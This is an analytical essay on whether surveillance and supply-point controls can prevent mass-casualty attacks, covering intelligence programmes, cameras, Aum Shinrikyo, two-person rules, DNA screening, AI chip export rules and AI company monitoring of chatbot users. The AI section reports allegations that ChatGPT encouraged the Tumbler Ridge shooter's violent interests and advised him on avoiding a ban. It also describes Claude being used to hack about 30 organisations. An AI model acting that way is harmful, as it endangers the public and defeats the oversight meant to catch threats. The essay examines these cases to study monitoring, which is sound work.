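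After the programme became public in 2013, the intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which either it or a separate programme aimed at foreigners abroad had contributed to a success. Twelve involved the phone records. The board sorted those twelve by how the records had helped, counting some cases more than once.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
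| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
| Directly contributed to disrupting an attack | 0 |

The one unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack. The agencies chose these cases themselves, which should have favoured the programme, so the zeros are more striking. A dissenting board member, Ms Cook, objected to judging the programme only by whether it had stopped an attack. The New York Times' *Watchdog Report Says N.S.A. Program Is Illegal and Should End* (2014) reported that she also thought it useful for sorting threats and for giving "peace of mind" when a suspect had no domestic links. Her point about police work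 is fair, but a programme of that kind can't replace another safeguard, because it finds very few attackers whom nobody suspected.

More selective surveillance did better. In September 2009 the NSA was reading the emails of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when an unknown person in the United States emailed him for advice about explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York to bomb the subway. Investigators questioned an imam, who warned Zazi that they were asking about him. Zazi abandoned the plan and flew home, where the FBI arrested him a week later.

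Zazi had intended to die in the attack, but gave it up when he learned that the authorities were investigating him. This is some evidence that the prospect of failure can deter someone who is willing to die. But the NSA found him only because he had sought advice by email from someone it already suspected. A person who needed no advice, or who got it from an AI model, might never have sent such an email.

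The board's later report, in July 2014, was much more favourable to the programme aimed at foreigners. In about 30 of the cases the board reviewed, that programme had provided the first clue to an unknown terrorist or plot. Together, the two reports suggest that states can find plots by tracing the contacts of known suspects, but offer little evidence that they can do so by collecting everyone's records and searching for a pattern.

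### Cameras and the fear of arrest

Studies that compare places with and without cameras find much smaller effects than the before-and-after figures Brin quoted from Glasgow and King's Lynn. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarises a review of 76 such studies. Drug crime was 20 per cent lower where there were cameras, and vehicle and property crime were each 14 per cent lower. The 29 studies that measured violent crime found no statistically significant effect overall. The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, estimates that cameras reduce violence by 4 per cent on average, but has low confidence in the figure.

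Cameras work better when somebody is watching the screens, and AI could make that cheap enough to do everywhere. Most of these studies are therefore weak evidence of what a city full of actively watched cameras could achieve. But the pattern by type of crime is discouraging. A car thief can wait until nobody is watching, while a man in a rage may not think about cameras at all, and a suicide attacker may want to be seen.

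Research on punishment helps explain the pattern. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) adds in *Perceptual Deterrence* that deterrence depends on how certain people believe punishment to be. In Denmark, taking DNA from people charged with serious crimes cut their later conviction rate by 42 per cent, according to Washington Monthly. Their offending probably fell by more than that, since having their DNA on file should have made those who reoffended easier to convict.

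This is good evidence for deterrence, one of monitoring's two functions. Surveillance that makes arrest nearly certain could prevent a lot of burglary, and perhaps some careless or greedy dealing in dangerous materials. But the Danish figure is an average over offenders, most of whom would rather stay out of prison. The others matter most for mass harm, and nobody has shown that cameras or DNA registers have any effect on them.

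### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had about 10,000 followers in Japan, large buildings and a chemical weapons programme that had run for years. If plots become easier to notice as more people take part, this one should have been easy to notice.

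There had been plenty of warnings. In 1989 a lawyer campaigning against the cult disappeared with his wife and baby son, and investigators found a cult badge in their home. In 1993 neighbors of its Tokyo headquarters complained of a foul smell. Officials took samples from the outside of the building, but scientists identified the anthrax in them only years later. Nobody died, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. In June 1994 cult members killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured.

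By the end of that year the police had found traces of sarin by-products near one of the cult's compounds, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day. The police planned raids for 22 March, but the cult learned of them and attacked two days earlier.

The neighbours reported a smell, as mutual monitoring requires, but they could not interpret it, and neither could the officials they told. The police had reason to be cautious, because the cult was a registered religious organisation and police persecution of religion before 1945 is bitterly remembered in Japan. Having many acquaintances makes a report more likely only if some of them are free to make one. Thousands of the cult's followers knew one another, but they were loyal to the leader and knew that he had dissidents killed.

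The timing of the attack also shows a weakness of interdiction, because attackers have time to discover an investigation when gathering proof takes months. Zazi abandoned his plot when he learned he was being investigated, but Aum's leaders brought their attack forward. Keeping an investigation secret in the final days may matter as much as detecting the plot.

### Watching people who have permission

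Some of the strictest mutual monitoring applies to people whose job is to handle dangerous things. The US armed forces' two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule is far narrower than Brin's cameras or Bostrom's freedom tag, and it avoids some of their main problems because each person knows whom to watch and what correct behaviour looks like, and is close enough to intervene.

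People who work with nuclear weapons go through a reliability programme that examines their health, finances, drinking and state of mind. The checks continue for as long as they hold the job, and colleagues must report worrying changes.

No one has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority. The two-person rule is part of the reason, but so are coded locks on the weapons, armed guards, and perhaps how few people would want to try. Loyalty can defeat even this kind of monitoring. In 2014 the US Air Force found that about 90 missile officers at a base in Montana had either cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating and kept quiet. All of them had passed the screening. Their silence shows that people who are required to report colleagues don't always do it. It doesn't mean they would have hidden something worse, because cheating on a test is much easier to excuse than misusing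 a missile.

Dangerous pathogens are harder to guard than warheads. A scientist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so counting what is in the freezer proves little, and researchers often work alone for long hours. The 2001 anthrax letters tested the safeguards. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main laboratory for defence against germ weapons, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The evidence is still disputed, and a National Academy of Sciences committee found in 2011 that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

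If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the failure was mostly in screening. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported in 2011 that he had a long history of disturbed and threatening behaviour, which should have kept him from getting a security clearance. Much of it was in medical records that the Army was entitled to see but had not examined. He had also worked unusual hours alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out. A second scientist in the room might have stopped him, but might also have missed an extra flask among his normal work.

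Investigators took nearly seven years to settle on Ivins, whom they had consulted as an anthrax expert during the investigation. They had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly named. Hatfill was innocent, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Detection after the attack was slow and seriously harmed an innocent person, even though few people in the world had the necessary skills and access.

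The US later tightened its rules for the most dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories must now assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. The US did not copy the nuclear system in full. A federal advisory board on biosecurity had argued in 2009 that the evidence that a national reliability programme would stop insiders was too weak to justify the burden on research.

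### The cockpit rule after Germanwings

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. Airlines had fitted strong cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to stop hijackers, but this door helped Lubitz by keeping the captain out.

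Several doctors knew that Lubitz was ill. French investigators found that one had recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash. No doctor told the airline or the aviation authorities. German doctors who broke confidentiality risked prosecution unless the danger was serious enough, and the rules did not make clear how serious it had to be. Lubitz also had reason to stay silent, because disclosing his illness would probably have ended his career.

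Within three days of the Germanwings crash, the European aviation safety agency recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. Many airlines adopted the rule immediately. In 2016 the agency let each airline decide after assessing its own risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, dropped the rule along with other German airlines. They argued that it did not make flying safer, because each swap kept the armoured door open longer and brought in people who had passed less screening than the pilots.

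The rule resembled the nuclear one, but a flight attendant may not be able to tell whether a pilot is entering the right altitude, or to overpower one who has decided to crash. The rule might still have deterred a person like Lubitz or delayed him until the captain got back in. There have been too few cases to tell whether its small protection against suicidal pilots outweighed the new risk at the door.

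European regulators put more effort into screening and support instead. Airlines must now assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and give them access to a programme where they can discuss problems with other pilots. The theory is that pilots are more likely to admit to being ill if they expect help rather than dismissal. The same approach could make mutual monitoring more effective in laboratories too, though it relies on the dangerous person wanting help.

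### Dangerous conversations with AI models

AI companies have recently become a largely new kind of monitor. A person who would never tell a friend about a plan may describe it to a chatbot, and the company running the chatbot can search the conversation.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to harm others, its automated tools send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers decide that there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, the company may tell the police. Anthropic also combines automated filters with human investigators. Its best documented success came in September 2025, when it noticed a group using Claude to try to hack into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts, and alerted victims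 and the authorities. This limited the damage, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

The most serious known failure involves a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, as Ali recounts in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI disclosed afterwards that it had detected the attacker's account in June 2025 and banned it for misuse connected with violence. Its staff had considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the suspect's name.

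Software picked one troubled teenager out of hundreds of millions of users, and people reviewed the case, so in that sense the monitoring worked. But the company failed to report what it knew, as friends and relatives often do, without their excuse of loyalty.

Later reporting has made the case look worse. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) described conversations in which the chatbot went along with the attacker's violent interests. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), it also gave advice on avoiding another ban. These are allegations, and Follman's original article did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If they are accurate, the product meant to detect the danger also helped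 the user hide it. The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had gone to court over an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, so outsiders still can't fully check the company's account.

A report in June 2025 might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew the attacker. They had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. Learning of the violent conversations might have persuaded them to act more firmly, or they might have recorded the information and done nothing more.

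OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it has loosened its criteria, so that reviewers can refer a case even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and that it would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria. This change should reduce the number of missed attackers but also cause more false alarms. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in 100,000 of them wrote something each week that met a loose standard, perhaps in a crime story or a fit of anger, the police would receive 8,000 reports a week. They might learn to ignore most of these, as overworked agencies already do with reports from the public.

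No company publishes figures showing how many of its reports were justified or how many attackers it missed. None of this monitoring covers models that people run on their own computers.

### How much the record can prove

Public records tend to make monitoring look better than it is. Police forces and intelligence agencies announce the plots they foil, including some that would have failed anyway and some that an undercover agent helped advance. But the records also omit successes, since people who give up on an attack for fear of being caught rarely tell anyone.

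Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's records show 40 foiled plots and 10 attacks. The apparent miss rate is 20 per cent, but the same records could fit a much higher or lower rate. If 30 of the foiled plots would have come to nothing anyway, the authorities stopped only 10 of 20 serious plots, and the miss rate is 50 per cent. If all 40 were serious and fear of the police deterred another 150 people who wanted to attack, only 10 of 200 would-be attackers succeeded, and the miss rate is 5 per cent.

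Even perfect records would contain too few cases to show how often monitoring fails. If a monitor had stopped all of the 20 attempts ever made, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a system with that miss rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 20. Showing with equal confidence that the miss rate was below 1 per cent would require about 300 stopped attempts in a row. There have not been 300 serious attempts to kill millions of people, and the first failure might be so destructive that nobody could go on collecting data. Officials could stage mock attempts instead, but volunteers posing as terrorists may not behave much like a patient person who has worked alone for years.

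Biological weapons might be easier to catch than the attacks in these studies. In more than half of the FBI's cases where the time was known, the shooter spent a week or less preparing, and 35 per cent of the shooters already owned the gun. Aum's weapons took years to develop, which gave people more chances to notice. But a cousin who hears a threat to shoot up a school knows what it means, whereas Aum's neighbours could report only a bad smell when the group released anthrax.

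The record supports making reporting easier, following the contacts of known suspects, and putting a second trained person in the room with the most dangerous materials. All of these may plausibly have prevented deaths. But where researchers can estimate the share of plotters who were stopped, it is far below the 99 per cent or more that would be necessary if a single successful plot could end civilization. On this evidence, a government that relied on monitoring alone would be assuming a level of performance that no monitor has yet shown.

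## Which dangerous technologies can be watched at the point of supply

Monitoring has a poor record against plotters who keep to themselves, but even they have to get materials and equipment from somewhere. A supply point is a material, service or machine that a dangerous project needs and that few providers control. A government can watch supply points without monitoring most people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies sell a certain machine to 20,000 customers a year. A check with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about 20 of them, compared with 8 million people if it covered everyone on Earth. The companies would also learn little about their customers beyond who they are and why they want the machine.

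Monitoring supply works only if the dangerous project needs something rare, visible and little used for innocent purposes. If the item is common or has a common substitute, a plotter can avoid the monitored suppliers. If inspectors can't see or measure it, they can't tell whether anyone is obeying the rules. And if millions of people have innocent uses for it, monitors still have to find the few dangerous people among them.

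Controls on a chemical can fail when producers can switch to a substitute, as happened in the drug trade. In 2006 the United States made pharmacies keep certain cold medicines behind the counter and record who bought them, because people were turning them into methamphetamine. The number of small home laboratories fell sharply at first, but large producers in Mexico later switched to a different starting chemical and supplied the market instead. Peterson and colleagues, who fear that weapon makers could use the drug trade's hidden channels, ask how many of those channels would survive if governments legalised drugs. Legalisation might make smuggling harder in general, but someone who needed only one small parcel could get it without a cartel's help.

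### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting all the conditions. The plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb comes from large industrial plants, and Peterson and colleagues note that even satellites can provide useful data on nuclear activity. According to Foresight Institute's chapter, listening for nuclear tests hardly intrudes on anyone, because people have no important private reason to do anything that resembles one. Bostrom writes that nobody believes a non-state group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon.

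Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear material by comparing what a plant received with what it holds and what it sent out, but measurement error limits what they can detect. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow only to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing without clearly showing in the accounts. The IAEA assumes 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals, while the plant's guards watch for theft.

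Supply controls work less well against governments, which can build their own plants, as North Korea did. For individuals, nuclear material is still almost impossible to get. According to the Foresight chapter, desktop factories working with molecular precision could one day make separating uranium isotopes, the hardest step in enrichment, as easy as 3D printing is today. If that happens, nuclear weapons could no longer be watched at the point of supply, and the "easy nukes" of Bostrom's thought experiment would become a real possibility.

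### DNA orders and benchtop machines

Biotechnology has no equivalent of plutonium. The best supply to watch is probably synthetic DNA, which a person would need to make a virus from a published genetic sequence. Most laboratories order it from specialist companies.

A company that screens its DNA orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. An expert reviews any match, because dangerous germs share many genes with harmless relatives. The company also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible use for the DNA. It may then fill the order, ask questions, refuse, or tell the authorities. These checks reveal much less about a scientist than a camera above the workbench would.

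Screening has several gaps. Software that looks for resemblance to known dangers may not recognise a new one. The customer check does little against a trusted expert with a good reason to order the material. Screening also can't stop someone who already has the germ. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he took the anthrax from his own laboratory's stocks.

The widest gap is that not every company has to screen. If nine companies in ten did, a plotter who picked one at random would avoid screening 10 per cent of the time, but one who looked for a company that didn't screen would avoid it every time. Screening by most companies therefore protects well against careless people but much less well against determined ones.

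As of late 2026, US policy still leaves this gap open. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, considers the government's new screening system workable but explains that it covers only federally funded science. A company that wants grantees' business has a reason to screen, and may find it simplest to screen every order, but one that sells only to private customers has no such reason. A lone attacker would probably be a private customer. NTI wants Congress to extend the system to everyone and points out that the legal text already exists.

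*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds unusual political support for a law requiring screening, from both parties and from the industry. The industry's support makes sense, since companies that screen pay for something that less careful rivals skip. The obstacles include gridlock in Congress and the risk that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Hopkins also thinks an American law could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell in the United States. The law would not affect foreign companies with no American customers.

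The European Union is also moving from voluntary towards mandatory screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of certain sensitive biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA, to check their customers and orders. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Britain published screening guidance in 2024, but companies do not have to follow it.

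Benchtop synthesisers could make these laws less useful. These machines let a laboratory make its own DNA, which saves time and keeps unpublished research confidential. No company receives an order for the DNA, so the supply point moves to the makers of the machines and of the chemicals they use. A manufacturer could sell only to customers it had checked, and build the machine to compare every sequence with the list before making it. But the machine would then be in the user's laboratory for years, and the first owner might sell it to somebody the manufacturer had never checked.

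Today's DNA synthesis machines mostly make short strands, which the user has to join together. The novices in the Boston laboratory trial struggled with this step, so it is a barrier for amateurs, though better machines would lower it. The Foresight chapter predicts that DNA synthesis will become cheap enough for people to print dangerous proteins or cells at home. Bostrom's proposal to sell DNA only as a service would keep the point of supply with the service providers, where it is now. The proposal would be much easier to adopt before thousands of laboratories own the machines.

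Even perfect screening would leave most laboratory work unobserved. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), therefore covers screening together with laboratory regulation and has separate chapters on detection, attribution and response.

### Hosted and open-weight AI models

People can use a hosted AI model, which runs on the developer's computers, or download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere. The opportunities for monitoring are very different in the two cases.

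| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Every request and answer | At most, who downloaded the original files |
| Filters on dangerous requests | The developer runs them and can improve them at any time | The user can leave them out |
| Refusals the developer trained into the model | The user can't retrain them away without the developer's permission | The user can weaken them with further training |
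| Response to misuse | The developer can ban the account or tell the police | Nobody may notice, and nobody can recall the files |
| Privacy of innocent users | Depends on the developer | Strong on the user's own computer |

Hosted AI models can be watched at the point of supply because they have few providers, which keep excellent records, but they also have an enormous number of innocent uses. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and work, so searching these conversations is much more intrusive than checking a parcel for uranium. Triggered disclosure, in which conversations are revealed only when set conditions are met, can reduce the intrusion.

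How much the logs protect people depends on the alternatives, because a plotter who can get equally good advice from an open-weight model has no reason to use a hosted one. If open-weight models were a year behind, monitoring hosted models would delay the plotter by about a year. That delay could be valuable if governments used it to extend DNA screening or install air filters, but someone would have to prepare defenses again for each new dangerous ability.

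Even open-weight models can be watched at some points of supply. The largest models need several expensive data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent, and a cloud company can check its customers' identities. Smaller models avoid this check because they run on a good home computer. The decision to publish is a better place to intervene, since a developer can test a model first and keep a dangerous one private, but the developer cannot recall a model once it is published.

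### Chips and the rule of November 2026

Governments can also try to control who can create a powerful model. Creating one takes thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of companies design and make nearly all the best ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), reminded exporters in May that licence rules also covered chips for Chinese companies' units abroad. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in another country that somebody else owned.

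A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such renting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which adds up the speed of the chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

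The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, as are recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

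The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading model in 2023. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses about 40 per cent of that, so 760 of them would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, a common legal cutoff for a powerful model, and about one year to do 10^25. The rule therefore allows a good deal of ordinary business while making it hard to train a very large model.

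This is a fairly unintrusive form of supply-point monitoring. A data centre has to know who its customers are, but the rule doesn't depend on anyone reading what they compute. Enforcement is harder, because a chip is small enough to carry and gives off no radiation. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had reached China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to between 750,000 and a million chips. This is one company's estimate, but even a tenth as many chips would be a large leak from a supply chain with so few manufacturers.

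Commercial interests also affect the controls. In January 2026 the US government began judging applications for licences to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The November rule tightened access to chips but formally abolished an export control on the weights of some AI models. That control had been part of a wider set of rules that the government never enforced.

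None of these measures targets lone individuals. Chip controls affect who can create a powerful model, but they do nothing once someone has published one.

### Why large purchases reveal less than they did

Inspectors find large AI projects partly by looking for large amounts of computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that this signal is weaker than outsiders had thought. Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, with under 10^26 operations. A LessWrong forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

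IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10^26 training operations could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

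It is also hard to tell from a large purchase what the buyer is doing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed rent of $2 per hour for an H100, training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that spending. An inspector who saw only the total bill could not tell whether the company had trained one such model, several or none.

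The next table shows how quickly the signal could fade if the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov suggests that new training methods may have brought a gain of about that size in 2026, but nobody knows whether such gains will continue.

| Time from now | Operations needed for the same ability | H100 chips needed to finish in 100 days | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
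|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 29,000 | $140 million |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | $15 million |
| 5 years | 4 × 10^23 | 120 | $600,000 |

A warehouse with 29,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small town and is hard to hide, but an ordinary office building could hold 120. At this rate, Anthropic's lower threshold would offset only about two years of progress. In a little over three years, a customer would be able to train today's 10^26-operation model in 100 days on the 760 chips that the export rule allows without a licence.

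BackslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every chip cluster large enough to use them. Another reader concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

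Nesov is less pessimistic because Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and the strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations. An agreement should be based on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, which could still be a lot. McCandlish also maintains that computing remains an important foundation for AI research. Chips are therefore still worth watching, but inspectors should expect to look for smaller and smaller projects.

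Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring the models instead, with limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. It would also be of little use against a secret project, because only somebody with access to the model can measure its loss, whereas a satellite may spot a data centre.

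### Limits built into desktop factories

Molecular manufacturing has no supply points yet because nobody can do it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the field as being at an early stage and identifies scaling up from tiny structures to large products as the main barrier. One of the most advanced techniques is DNA origami, in which researchers design strands of DNA that fold themselves into boxes, gears and other shapes. It uses synthetic DNA, so for now DNA companies are a supply point for this kind of nanotechnology too.

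The older proposals concern a desktop factory that could make almost anything from cheap chemicals. Watching the chemicals would be hopeless, so the supply point would have to be the factory itself. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler suggested building "limited assemblers", which could make only certain things. In 2003, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology applied the idea to desktop factories with built-in restrictions. Such a factory might make only designs that an authority had approved, and check each one over a network before starting. The authority would learn what people made without needing to watch them.

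Many colour copiers already do something similar on a small scale: they detect a pattern printed on banknotes and block the copy. This works because there are few kinds of banknote and central banks design them to be recognisable. Weapons would be harder to detect this way because they come in many forms and their designers would be unlikely to mark them.

A factory that refused only designs on a list of known weapons would therefore miss new ones. Allowing only approved designs would be safer, but someone would have to judge each one, and at molecular scale a design's structure may not reveal its purpose. Shvydun and colleagues describe DNA structures that could carry a drug through the body and release it when they meet a particular molecule. A similar carrier could hold a poison. The reviewer would have to know what was inside and what would trigger the release, and also where the user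 intended to put the carrier, which the design wouldn't show.

Designers could avoid some of this by letting users combine only ready-made blocks too large to act on individual molecules. The factory could then make chairs, bicycles and perhaps computers, and a reviewer could judge them roughly as a safety inspector does today. But the factory could not make new medicines, one of the main reasons to want the technology. Researchers would ask for unrestricted machines, and somebody would have to decide whom to trust with them.

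The restrictions would also have to survive attempts to remove them. People regularly unlock phones and game consoles, usually with little harm. Unlocking a factory that could make other factories would be far more serious. If each machine could copy itself in a day, one unrestricted machine could become about a million in 20 days, and there would no longer be a single point of supply to watch. Limits on copying are therefore the most important restrictions, and the first maker would have to build them in from the start.

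The table gives rough judgments of the four technologies as they stand in late 2026, except for molecular manufacturing, where the rating is a guess about a future machine.

| Technology | Scarcity of what the project needs | Visibility | Innocent use | Number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | High | Low for weapons-grade material | Very few, mostly under state control |
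| Biotechnology | Low to medium | Medium for DNA orders, low for laboratory work | High | Many, and more as benchtop machines spread |
| AI | High for leading chips, none for published models | High for hosted models and large data centres, low for private computers | Very high | Few for chips and leading hosted models, unlimited for copies of open-weight models |
| Molecular manufacturing | Low for ingredients, high for the first factories | Very low at molecular scale | Very high | None yet, perhaps one at first, and unlimited if factories can copy themselves |

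## Who controls the monitors and how far their authority must reach

If a dangerous project requires nothing rare, controlling supplies won't stop it, so a government has to watch people instead. Whoever runs the surveillance gains power over everyone it covers, and critics argue that this power could eventually do as much harm as the attackers.

### How a monitoring authority could fail

Peterson and her co-authors argue in the Foresight Institute chapter on physical threats that giving a government the means to watch and overpower everyone doesn't remove the danger of malicious individuals, because a government consists of individuals. Doing so may increase the danger, because people who want to misuse power will compete for the offices that hold most of it. Honest officials would become targets too, since anyone who could threaten or blackmail them could gain use of the system.

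The chapter uses Google as an example of good intentions. Its employees believed they would never do evil, yet they let the company gather a huge amount of private email in one place, in readable form. A foreign state hacked the company, and American officials demanded its customers' information with national security letters, which the chapter calls unconstitutional. A worldwide archive of sound and video would be a far more tempting target.

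Automation could also remove the people who might refuse a bad order. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov ignored a warning system that falsely reported five incoming American missiles. A police robot would act on a false alarm or a corrupt order unless it was designed to refuse. Peterson and her co-authors expect governments to deploy such robots before anyone knows how to design them that way.

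The chapter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who is more worried about having only one authority. If one of 200 states destroys itself through civil war or a disastrous policy, others survive and can take over what is left, whereas a world government that destroyed itself would leave no survivors. Hanson suspects that the temptation to create such a government explains why astronomers have found no alien civilizations. That is speculation, but his argument about survivors doesn't depend on it.

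Another economist, Bryan Caplan, argued in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat* that a totalitarian world government could outlast earlier tyrannies. Past totalitarian regimes lost wars, or softened after a dictator died and reformers took over. Their subjects and officials could also see that people in freer countries lived better. A world government would have no foreign enemies or freer neighbours, and better technology might help it keep reformers from rising. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more. He raised his estimate to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall at all. He admitted that these figures were guesses, but the 250-fold gap between the last two shows how much protection he thought independent countries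 provide.

Whether the risk of tyranny is worth taking depends on how great the original danger is. In an example with invented numbers, a worldwide authority stops 99 per cent of attempts to end civilization but has a 1 per cent chance each decade of becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove.

| Attempts to end civilization | Chance of collapse within a century, without monitoring | Chance of collapse or permanent tyranny within a century, with monitoring |
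|---|---|---|
| One every 10 years | over 99.9% | 18% |
| One every 100 years | 63% | 10% |
| One every 1,000 years | 10% | 10% |

Monitoring is easily worth the risk in the top row, but in the bottom row it replaces one danger with another of the same size. Nobody knows the true value of either risk. The comparison also treats permanent tyranny as no better than collapse, which many people would dispute, since people living under a tyranny are at least alive.

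Bostrom accepts much of this criticism. He writes that better means of control could protect despots from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. People who know that everything they say is recorded might keep to safe opinions. He adds that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, the government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

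As Brin warned, the loss of dissent would also make the monitors worse at their job, because outsiders who noticed a mistake might be afraid to criticise the agency watching them.

### What informers and cameras did to dissent and trust

By 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 180,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, tested whether the spying had effects that outlasted the regime. Because the Stasi recruited more heavily in some districts than in others, the study compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Such counties could be much alike and still have had different numbers of informers, so a later difference between them is more likely to result from the spying than a difference between distant regions would be.

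After German reunification, people in counties that had been spied on more heavily trusted one another and public institutions less. They had lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), an earlier version of the study, also found fewer patents per person and larger population losses in these counties through the 1990s and 2000s.

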